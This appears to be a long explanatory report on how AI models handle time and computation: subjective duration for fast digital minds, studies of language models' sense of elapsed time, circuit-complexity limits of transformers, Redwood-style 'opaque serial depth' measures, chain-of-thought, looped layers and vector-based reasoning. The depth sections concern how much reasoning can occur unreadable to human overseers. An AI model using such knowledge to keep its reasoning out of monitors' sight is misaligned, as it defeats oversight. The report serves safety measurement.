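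The mind can work on other things in the meantime. Suppose each project alternates an hour-long experiment with eight subjective hours of thinking about the results. At a k of 1,000, the thinking takes 29 seconds, so the mind would need about 125 other projects to fill each hour of waiting. Switching between projects greatly raises its throughput if it has enough laboratories, but no single project finishes sooner.

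Hanson thinks an em economy might double in size every few weeks, largely because factories could make new workers as quickly as other equipment, and less because ems think fast. He bases the doubling time partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods.

### Whether the time would feel longer

Suppose a computer simulates an ordinary day in someone's life at 1,000 times normal speed, in a virtual world that runs equally fast. In 86 seconds, the simulated person eats breakfast, sits through a dull meeting, and goes to bed, and would say that a day had passed. The case for proportionality is that the same mental states occur in the same order at any speed, and nothing in them reveals how fast the computer is running. If the person is conscious at all, it seems natural to say that the 86 seconds contain a day of experience.

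In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks this is less obvious than it looks. He distinguishes judged duration (a belief about how much time has passed) from felt duration (how quickly time seems to pass in experience). Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain. The simulated person's report that a day has passed is evidence of judged duration. It is much less clear what felt duration is, and Mogensen examines two theories of it.

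According to the first theory, time seems slow when our thoughts speed up relative to the events we perceive. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour recalled the few seconds before the car stopped as lasting about five minutes. On this theory, the simulated person notices nothing strange at breakfast, because the virtual coffee cools at the usual rate relative to their thoughts. A mind running at the same speed would feel time drag if it watched a real teacup fall. How slowly time seems to pass would therefore depend on the mind's surroundings as well as its speed.

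The other theory holds that experience consists of separate frames, somewhat like a film, and that an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Some evidence from vision supports the existence of frames. In one experiment that Mogensen describes, people watched a stream of lines with small sideways shifts in opposite directions. Two shifts within 450 milliseconds of each other canceled out. But when there were three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two canceled out, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that the brain processes what it sees in batches. The experiment doesn't show that a mind with more batches per second feels more time, and some researchers doubt the evidence for frames altogether.

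*Time and the Observer* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992) gives another reason for caution. It distinguishes when the brain represents an event from when the brain represents that event as happening. If a red spot flashes and then a green one flashes nearby, people often see a single spot that moves and changes color on the way. The brain can't work out the color change until the green spot appears, but people experience the change as happening before then. Similarly, a process that lasts a millisecond could represent an event as lasting a second, so the simulated day might seem like a day to the person in it. But a program that does a day's worth of processing without representing any duration gives us no reason to think it feels a day pass.

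Animals offer a partial test, since their senses work at different speeds. The critical flicker-fusion frequency is the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. It is about 60 flashes a second for people, 15 for leatherback turtles, 146 for a small bird called the pied flycatcher, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. Healy and colleagues compared vertebrates in 2013 and found that small animals with fast metabolisms tend to have higher rates. Some people infer that a flycatcher experiences more time in each second than a turtle does.

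Jason Schukraft examined that inference in Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?* and estimated about a 40 percent chance that, even in ideal conditions, the measure roughly tracks subjective time. The limited experimental evidence suggests that differences in the measure don't match differences in how long animals judge intervals to be. A high-speed camera can register thousands of flashes a second, but nobody supposes that it experiences time as passing slowly. Species could also have evolved different flicker-fusion frequencies for reasons unrelated to subjective time, since a bird that catches flies needs fast eyes. *The speed of sight*, by Haarlem, O’Connell and colleagues, similarly relates the variation between species to their different ecological demands.

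These questions matter for ethics if pain is worse when it feels longer. Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* argues that, other things being equal, songbirds and honeybees in pain probably suffer more per minute than comparable animals with slower experience. By the same logic, a digital mind running at a million times human speed could suffer for 19 subjective years in ten minutes. Mogensen disagrees, arguing that thinking faster relative to outside events does not make a pain worse in itself if its intensity and clock duration stay the same.

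He finds only one plausible way the number of frames could matter in general. Perhaps pain comes in short bursts with unconscious gaps between them, and a faster frame rate packs the bursts more tightly. The pain would then be worse only because it fills more clock time. If a burst lasts x milliseconds and a gap y, closing all the gaps makes the pain worse by a factor of at most 1 + y/x. With bursts of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 10, for example, the limit is about 1.33, far below a million.

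Mogensen replies to the simulation argument by imagining a very simple mind that feels a constant pain and remembers only the last few milliseconds. In one case the mind exists for one second, and in another for two. Each moment t of the shorter pain can be paired with moment 2t of the longer one, and the mind could never tell the paired moments apart. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse. So two experiences can be indistinguishable from the inside, in this sense, without being equally bad.

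The example does show that, but it differs from the simulated day because the simple mind keeps no track of time, while the simulated person remembers the morning in the evening. A reader of Mogensen's summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, raised a further difficulty. Lowering a processor's clock speed mostly lengthens the pauses between steps, and the steps take about as long as before. If the pauses are like dreamless sleep, a slower run adds no experience. In the summary, Mogensen put the chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at 10 to 30 percent, against Schukraft's 70, and added that his view wasn't very stable. This dispute doesn't affect calculations about planning and waiting, which concern only how much thinking a mind gets done.

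### Whether language models can tell how much time has passed

Current language models compute only when a program sends them something to process. If an agent starts an hour-long experiment and the surrounding program calls the model again when the experiment ends, the model does not run in between. Its wait lasts zero subjective days instead of 42, because the speed-up factor applies only while the model is running. Unless its context window includes the time, the model cannot directly determine whether a second or a week has passed.

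A model also can't time itself while it writes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take four seconds to generate on an A100 and 20 on a home computer. The prompt doesn't indicate which machine the model is running on.

A model can still infer from the length of a text how long it took to generate. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers, told them that the generation speed was constant, and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer. The models chose correctly 67 to 92 percent of the time, and 93 to 100 percent when the prompt included token counts. The researchers then added false timestamps that gave the longer answer the shorter time, and counted a choice as correct if it followed the timestamps. The two small models scored 13 and 16 percent,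 the two large ones 40 and 49, and two models trained to reason in writing 94 and 99. The test measures whether a model can work out durations from written evidence, which doesn't require it to notice time passing.

Wang and colleagues also put models under time pressure. When a user claimed to be in a hurry, average answer length fell by 5 to 11 percent, depending on the set of questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a game on an eight-by-eight grid, models had to find a bomb before it exploded, and every 500 tokens of reasoning used up five seconds of simulated time. Two of the four models wrote less and less as time ran out. The game displayed the remaining time at every step, so the models did not have to estimate it.

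Garikaparthi asked GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models, without access to a clock, to estimate beforehand how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, which ranged from writing a trivial program to writing a difficult one. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both often predicted tens of seconds or even minutes for tasks that took a few seconds, which suggests that they were drawing on human working times from their training data. Their estimates rose somewhat with the actual durations (correlations of 0.55 and 0.35), but the small models' estimates were not significantly related to them.

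The models also had to pick which of two tasks would take longer. On 26 pairs chosen so that simple rules of thumb would fail, they were right 46 to 58 percent of the time, which is about chance. GPT-5 was right on only two of the 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker. Eleven pairs is a small sample, and many of the times were close together, so this is weaker evidence than the estimates in seconds.

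The models were hardly more accurate when asked how long a task had taken after they finished it. GPT-4o's estimates averaged 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it eight, and GPT-5's averaged 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. In six longer jobs with tools, such as building a web page or debugging a project, the advance estimates were off by a factor of five to ten, and GPT-4o reported 30 seconds for work that had lasted ten minutes. OpenAI's newer models may do better. *AgentTime* (2026) tests the more practical skill of working for as long as a user asks.

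Showing models the time helps a great deal in some tasks. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated. They closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns, which they could count in the conversation. They often did much worse under a real-time limit. Displaying the time left raised more than sixfold the odds that a model would accept an offer.

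Timestamps help less when the model has to judge what the elapsed time means. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, such as a stock price or a regulation, and the user asked about it again after a shorter or longer gap. The agent could answer from the earlier result or check again. The researchers asked at least five people what the agent should do in each case and kept the 3,016 cases on which they clearly agreed. On a measure where guessing would score 50 percent, the models scored close to that without timestamps. With a timestamp on every message, the best model still scored below 65 percent. It could read how many minutes had passed, but often misjudged whether the information would have changed in that time. Reminding models in the prompt to consider the time helped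 most of them only a little, but further training on such cases was more promising.

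## The fixed number of steps in one forward pass

A standard transformer goes through the same number of steps for every token it writes, however hard the question is. Suppose someone asks a 60-layer model for the capital of France. The prompt passes through the 60 layers and the model writes "Paris". Someone else describes 40 swaps of five cups, one of which hides a ball, and asks where the ball ends up. A person would take far longer over this question, but if the model has to answer without writing out any working, the prompt still passes through only 60 layers.

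Each forward pass does a lot of computation in parallel, though, since each layer works on all the prompt's tokens at once and each token's vector contains thousands of numbers.

A model can carry a silent line of thought from one token to the next only to a limited extent, through the keys and values it keeps from earlier tokens. Layer 21 can use what layer 20 computed for the current token or an earlier one, but layer 5 can't, because it reads only the output of layer 4. Every silent chain of steps therefore moves up through the layers and can go no further than the last one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that information can get from the late layers back to the early ones only through the text that the model writes.

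### Circuit depth, AC⁰ and TC⁰

Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, describes such computations as circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, simple elements that each turn their inputs into one output. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length and ask how size and depth grow with input length.

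AC⁰ is the class of problems that a circuit family can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, with the same depth for every input length and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. An AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs, so a single OR gate can check whether a string of any length contains a 1. But no circuit family of this kind can tell whether more than half of the bits are 1.

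TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. A single threshold gate can determine whether a majority of its inputs are 1. Because these gates can count, constant-depth circuits that use them can do a surprising amount, including multiplying together a long list of large numbers.

A third class, NC¹, limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, so lengthening the input from a thousand bits to a million roughly doubles the depth. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe it also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

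### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that each of its numbers has at most a few times log n bits for an input of n tokens. For 131,072 tokens, log₂ n is 17, so the assumption is close to the 16 or 32 bits of real models. A number with that many bits can record a position in the text but can't hold the whole text. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation had assumed unlimited precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the TC⁰ limit to precision far higher than anyone could use in practice.

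The proof also assumes that the small networks inside the layers need little memory, and that the model answers without reading any of its own output. Attention adds up values from n tokens, and threshold gates can add n short numbers at constant depth. The small networks process each token separately, so they add little depth. The depth of each layer therefore doesn't grow with n, and neither does the depth of a fixed stack of layers.

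Whether a problem lies outside TC⁰ depends on unproven conjectures. The table lists examples from Merrill and Sabharwal and from the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023). L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, P is the class it can solve in a reasonable time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in a reasonable time.

| Problem | Beyond a fixed-depth transformer if |
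|---|---|
| Combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Evaluating a long true-or-false formula | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network | TC⁰ ≠ L |
| Solving a system of linear equations | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Finding out whether any assignment makes a logical formula true | TC⁰ ≠ NP |

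The conjectures get safer towards the bottom of the table, because each class contains the ones above it. If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, it also differs from L, P and NP.

Transformers are practical to train at a huge scale because they compute so much in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this reflects a general tradeoff, and that any equally parallel design may have similar limits. They call this idea speculative and mention that the restriction might even help a model learn. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gave the idea some support by proving that two common state-space models, S4 and Mamba, can't compute anything outside TC⁰ either, even though they pass a running summary from token to token.

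### Keeping track of a shuffle

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and composing permutations means applying them in order to find the overall result. If balls A, B, C, D and E start in positions 1 to 5, swapping positions 1 and 3 gives C B A D E, then swapping 3 and 5 gives C B E D A, and finally swapping 2 and 4 gives C D E B A. A model has to work out where each ball is after a long list of such swaps.

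A light switch is much easier to track than the balls, because only the number of flips matters and threshold gates can count them. With swaps, the order matters too. If we had swapped 3 and 5 first and then 1 and 3, the balls would have been in the order E B A D C.

Some problems that depend on order can still be solved in a fixed number of steps, however. With four objects or fewer, a circuit can break the task into a fixed number of counting steps, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) cites a proof that constant-depth transformers can handle all cases of this kind. With five objects, this decomposition no longer exists. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into composing permutations of five objects, so if TC⁰ contained this task, it would contain all of NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses the task to study how models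 keep track of changing situations, both for this reason and because its structure is simple.

Many familiar tasks contain the same problem. Merrill and colleagues give the examples of a program that swaps the values of variables, a story in which five people trade coins, and a chess game. They show how a sequence of legal chess moves can swap any two of five pieces, so following a game is at least as hard as following the balls. This holds if the notation gives only each move's start and end squares. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves a similar result for tracking five or more objects in a video.

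Merrill and colleagues also tested whether small models can learn the task. They trained transformers and other networks to give the running result after each permutation in a list, and recorded how many layers each design needed to exceed 90 percent accuracy. A recurrent network, which updates its state after every item, needed only one layer for every list length tested. Transformers needed more layers as the lists got longer.

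The transformers also needed more layers for longer lists on an easier version of the task, which does lie within TC⁰. Either transformers can't do everything TC⁰ circuits can, or a solution with a fixed number of layers exists but training doesn't find it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a model may have too few layers for a problem that the theorem doesn't rule out.

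### What the theorem doesn't establish about one model

The theorem is asymptotic, so it applies to inputs longer than some unspecified length. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer may solve any of these problems when the input is short.

A solver can combine the 40 cup swaps from the beginning of this section in pairs, like the eight numbers in the earlier addition example, and finish after six rounds instead of working through the swaps one at a time. If each layer did one round, a 60-layer model could combine 2⁶⁰ swaps, far more than would fit in any context window. So if such a model gets the cups wrong, the theorem doesn't explain its failure. More likely, training never produced this method, or the model can't carry it out accurately.

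Like the formal arguments of Liu and colleagues about deep problems, the theorem concerns exact solutions to every case, so a model may still be right on most of the cases people ask about. It also applies only to a single pass. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* notes that a transformer with just one or two layers can compose permutations of any number of objects if it writes down its intermediate steps, which the next section covers.

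### Counting the steps in Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a number for a particular model instead of a complexity class. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of steps that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. Each gate in their circuits either combines two numbers, by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or applies a function to a single number. They then mark the points that people can read, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens of the prompt and the tokens it writes. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between marked points, again measured on the shallowest suitable circuit.

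Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a circuit they can construct. This gives an upper bound on the minimum number of steps, as would any circuit that computes the function. They illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

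| Part of the network | Steps that must happen in order | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight; apply the ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply four values by weights; add them in two rounds; apply the ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply four values by weights; add them in two rounds | 3 |

The network does 47 operations, with a total depth of 9. Making the hidden layers much wider would increase the depth far less than the number of operations. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, the additions would take ten rounds instead of two, which would raise the depth to 25, while the number of operations would rise to over two million.

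The same reasoning gives a formula for transformers. Let L be the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of each token's vector, also called the width. Each layer adds up numbers across the vector, which takes about log₂ D rounds, and attention adds up values across tokens, which takes about log₂ T. The opaque serial depth is therefore

O(L(log T + log D)),

where O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. Depth is proportional to the number of layers but grows very slowly with the length of the text and the width of the model.

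Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the constants for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. The bounds below are for the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Weights | Layers | Width | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 |

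The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects depth even less. For the 1B model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps for a text of T tokens, so cutting the text from 32,768 tokens to 1,024 lowers it by only 40. One reason is that only four of the 26 layers attend to the whole text, while the other 22 attend to at most 512 tokens.

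Counting by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does it in seconds. Its bounds are about 28 percent higher because it misses some shortcuts. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but much of the gap comes from the example having only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48.

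### Redwood Research's version

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for deciding which points in a computation count as readable. A model's output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code, and if its developers haven't since added new symbols or made it use the old ones as a code for something else. Developers can apply this rule before training a model, using only its design and training plan. The drawback is that written reasoning still counts as readable even if it turns into gibberish during training. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that doesn't depend on how training turns out.

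For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose a model has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Then log₂ d is 13 and log₂ S is 17, so each layer has a depth of 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model has a depth of 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 steps and doubling the width adds 240, but doubling the number of layers adds 5,160.

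This number can't be compared with the Gemma 3 figures above, because the two methods use different basic operations. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and apply a ReLU. The other method counts that as three steps. Sheffield and colleagues can also pack two 16-bit numbers into one value, and they do some operations in parallel that Brown-Cohen and colleagues do in sequence. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, compared with 4,490 under the other method. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both counted in the same way.

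Open models have become only slightly deeper in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many weights per token would be about twice as deep. If training computation continues to grow fivefold a year, they expect depth to double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in writing exceeds 17,000 on their measure of depth. Developers have mostly added sequential computation by having models write more.

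Less is known about closed models. Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues developed the measure, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so the current models' depth can't be calculated from this. Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it if those were shallower than GPT-4.

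Sheffield and colleagues also describe cases where their measure is misleading. In each of its 61 layers, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. The procedure uses no learned weights and hardly any computation, so it can't be doing hidden reasoning, and they call the high score a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. It replaces some ordinary attention with a method that updates a running state, which makes it deeper than a standard transformer of its size. Sheffield and colleagues think this extra depth is a real concern, though probably a smaller one than if the same depth came from stacking more layers. A version of the measure that gives less weight to steps involving little computation might handle both cases better.

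### The hundred-step argument about the brain

People also do some things in very few sequential steps, as the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet a person can recognize a face or understand a word in about half a second. At five milliseconds per step, that is only about 100 steps in a row. An ordinary computer program for the same task might need millions, so the brain must do most of the computation in parallel.

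A hundred neuron steps can't be compared directly with the 60 layers in our example, because a neuron's step and a layer are different units. A neuron can combine thousands of inputs at once. Adding 8,192 inputs in pairs takes 13 rounds, so a chain of 100 neurons would have a depth of at least 1,300 if we counted it in two-input operations. That is in the same range as Sheffield and colleagues' figure for Gemma 3 1B, but the comparison is rough because real neurons do more than add.

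Feedback weakens the comparison further. Many connections in the brain run from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, so a result can pass through the same neurons again. The limit of 100 steps comes from the half-second deadline, not the brain's structure. Someone who silently thinks about the cups for a minute has time for 12,000 steps of five milliseconds each. Many of those steps won't contribute to the answer, but the person can keep thinking without speaking or writing. A standard transformer can't send a result back to its first layer without writing a token, so one forward pass is more like a person's first glance at a problem than a minute of thought.

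### What a wide, shallow computation is good for

A forward pass is well suited to recalling facts and recognizing patterns, because the model can compare the prompt with much of what it has learned at once. It is much less suited to tasks in which each result depends on the one before. If looking up a fact takes ten layers, a 60-layer model might look up hundreds of unrelated facts in parallel, but at most six in a row when each depends on the previous one. For example, to name the mayor of the city where a novel's author was born, the model has to find the author, then the city, then the mayor. The later lookups also have to happen in later layers, so they may be unable to use knowledge that only the early layers contain.

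Planning can require much longer chains, since each action changes what is possible afterwards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, no low-depth circuit of reasonable size can solve every case of a standard mathematical version of the planning problem. A model might still choose a strong chess move in one pass if the position resembles many in its training data. It would have more trouble with an unfamiliar position where finding the right move requires working through ten replies in order. A later section covers experiments on how much today's models can do in one pass.

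## Adding steps by writing them down or looping through the layers

A model can get past the limit of one forward pass by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. Suppose the 60-layer model in the cup example writes the ball's position after every swap. In the first pass, it works out that the ball moved from cup 2 to cup 5, and the last layer makes "5" the most likely token. The program appends "5" to the text. In the next pass, the vector for "5" enters at layer 1, so all 60 layers can use a result that previously existed only after layer 60. The model then looks up the second swap and writes where that swap moves a ball in cup 5.

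Each of these steps is easy, because the new position depends only on the previous one and a single swap. After the model writes 40 positions, the chain of computation is 2,400 layers long, although the model has only 60 layers.

### How much power written steps add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved how much a transformer gains in this way. Take any circuit of T gates, each an AND, OR or NOT, where T grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute the same function if it first writes about T tokens. In their notation,

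SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1],

where log n is the length of each token's vector, up to a constant factor, and the 1 means that every number in the model has a fixed number of bits.

In the proof, the model writes one token per gate. Suppose a circuit has inputs x₁ and x₂, a NOT gate that reverses x₁, and an AND gate that combines the result with x₂. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate, reads back that 1 and x₂, and writes 1 for the AND gate. The vector marking each position in the text also contains the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and the small network combines them. Every value goes back in at the first layer, so the last gate is no harder to compute than the first, however deep the circuit is.

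If the number of written tokens can grow as a fixed power of n, the transformer can solve every problem in P, including following a shuffle of five objects, finding a path through a network and solving a system of linear equations. Real models have much longer vectors than the theorem requires, so one pass can do far more than one gate. Li and colleagues also proved that if the vectors can grow as a power of n and the numbers have about log n bits, T written tokens let the model combine about T + 1 whole TC⁰ circuits.

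Writing only a few tokens adds much less. Suppose a prompt has 131,072 tokens and the model may write only 17 more, each a 0 or a 1. There are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible texts. A circuit can check them all at once and keep the one the model would have written, so it needs hardly any extra depth. In general, writing log n tokens doesn't take a transformer beyond TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly found that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to n adds much more.

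The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. It also allows a different transformer for each input length and encodes the circuit in the vectors that mark each token's position, which no real model does.

### Experiments on problems that need many steps

Li and colleagues therefore tested whether small transformers could learn such tasks. Each model trained for a million training steps, with 64 new examples in each. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others to write the intermediate results first. A third group had to predict the intermediate results but could not read them back. This group tested whether written steps help only because they give a model more to learn from.

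Only the models that wrote out steps did well at composing permutations of five objects. In most cases, models that gave only the answer were right about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing one number out of five.

In iterated squaring, the model repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. If it starts with 2 and p is 11, the results are 4, 5, 3, 9 and 4. Some cryptography assumes that, for suitable values of p, using more processors can't make n squarings much faster. A single-layer transformer could do the task perfectly if it wrote down each result, but the task was hard for models to learn without written steps. The experiment didn't test the cryptographic assumption, because it used primes below 1,000, which don't meet the required conditions.

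The last hard task was to work out the output of a circuit from a list of its gates. Written steps again gave the best results, and the gain was largest for models with few layers. For comparison, Li and colleagues included addition modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel. Shallow models that predicted the intermediate results without reading them back performed well on this addition task at moderate lengths. The experiments used tiny models from 2024, each trained for one task, so the results illustrate the theorem but don't show how well current models reason.

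Liu and colleagues define serial problems more strictly. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit family of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log n. The shuffle does not qualify, because a circuit can combine the swaps in pairs. A better example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells according to eight simple rules. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no general method can find a cell's state after many updates much faster than doing the updates in order.

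Predicting how colliding objects move can be equally hard. If a ball rolls behind a wall in a video and the model hasn't kept track of it, the model has to replay the collisions since the ball was last visible. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be one reason generated videos often break the laws of physics.

They say recurrent networks, repeated layers and written reasoning can all overcome the limit of a single pass. They also proved that diffusion models can't if each pass has constant depth, even with infinitely many passes, so running passes one after another is not enough by itself.

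### What a written step costs

A token carries very little information. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, choosing one conveys at most 17 bits. The vector the model uses to choose it might have 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits in total, but only the token gets back to layer 1. The model can spread a larger result over several tokens, but each takes another pass.

The token also has to contain something useful. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which models that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered directly. Their explanation is that a dot does not carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

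Written steps also take time and fill up the context window. At 80 tokens a second, the 40 cup positions take half a second, but long reasoning can take minutes. Mistakes can build up too. If each written position has a 99 percent chance of being right, all 40 are right only 67 percent of the time, unless the model detects and corrects an error.

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares written reasoning with writing out the steps of a hard math problem. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 might write 340, keep 68 in mind, and then write 408. Writing helps because people can hold only a few things in mind at once, but they also keep thinking between notes. A standard transformer has to put more of its thinking into its notes than a person does, though it writes them much faster.

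### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer can take more steps without writing anything. It sends the vectors from the end of a stack of layers back to the start and runs them through the same weights again before choosing a token. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Raschka describes several recent models that use it.

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Loops | Layers in sequence per token |
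|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| A 3.5-billion-weight research model from 2025 | 8 | 8 | 36 |
| The same research model | 8 | 64 | 260 |

The research model has eight layers and loops only the middle four. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use.

Looping multiplies the serial depth of the layers it covers. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, the 60-layer model in the previous section has a depth of 5,160, which would rise to 20,640 if it looped all its layers four times. But the resulting 240 layers are still a fixed number, so the model would remain limited to TC⁰ in a single pass. Looping can escape that limit only if the number of loops grows with the length of the input.

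*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proved that a transformer whose depth grows with log n, where n is the input length, can follow a shuffle of any length and decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Each time the input doubles, the model needs only a fixed number of extra layers. By contrast, writing log n tokens leaves a transformer within TC⁰. Extra layers are more powerful because they pass on the full vectors of all the tokens, while a written token passes on only which token was chosen.

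Looping mainly saves the memory needed to store a model's weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B stores about half as many layer weights as a model with 44 different layers, but it does about as much computation per token and stores as many keys and values. Its developers found that adding a third loop brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

More loops seem to improve a model's reasoning but not its memory for facts. Raschka describes experiments in which looping barely changed the number of stored facts but improved performance on multi-step math problems. In the 2025 research model, scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, mostly leveled off after about eight loops, while scores on math word problems and programming kept improving with more loops. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* found that k layers looped L times came close to an ordinary model with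 k × L layers on many reasoning tasks, according to *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Estimates of how much computation looping saves differ widely. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) says studies have found that looped models match standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with the same number of weights and about the same computation per token. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation to predict equally well. The smaller estimate is more convincing, because running a layer a second time takes about as much computation as running a new one.

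### Letting each token have its own number of loops

A model could save computation by looping fewer times on easy tokens than on hard ones. In the Universal Transformer, a small trained function produces a halting probability for each token after each loop, and the model stops looping on a token when its probabilities add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a token whose first probability is 0.95 stops after one loop, while a token with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2 stops after four. The 2025 research model can instead stop when another loop hardly changes its prediction for the next token.

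Mixture-of-Recursions, also from 2025, trains a small router to set how many loops each token gets. The same word can get one loop in one sentence and three in another. An ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size tested, 135 million weights, but Mixture-of-Recursions matched it at larger sizes and often did better.

With methods like these, the maximum number of loops limits serial depth, and most tokens use less than the maximum depth. This may not save time, however. For example, Ouro has a trained gate that chooses which loop supplies the output, but its released code runs all four loops before choosing.

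### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some designs pass a vector from one step of reasoning to the next. In Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a 2024 method, the model's final vector becomes its next input without first becoming a token. The model can take several such steps before it goes back to writing words.

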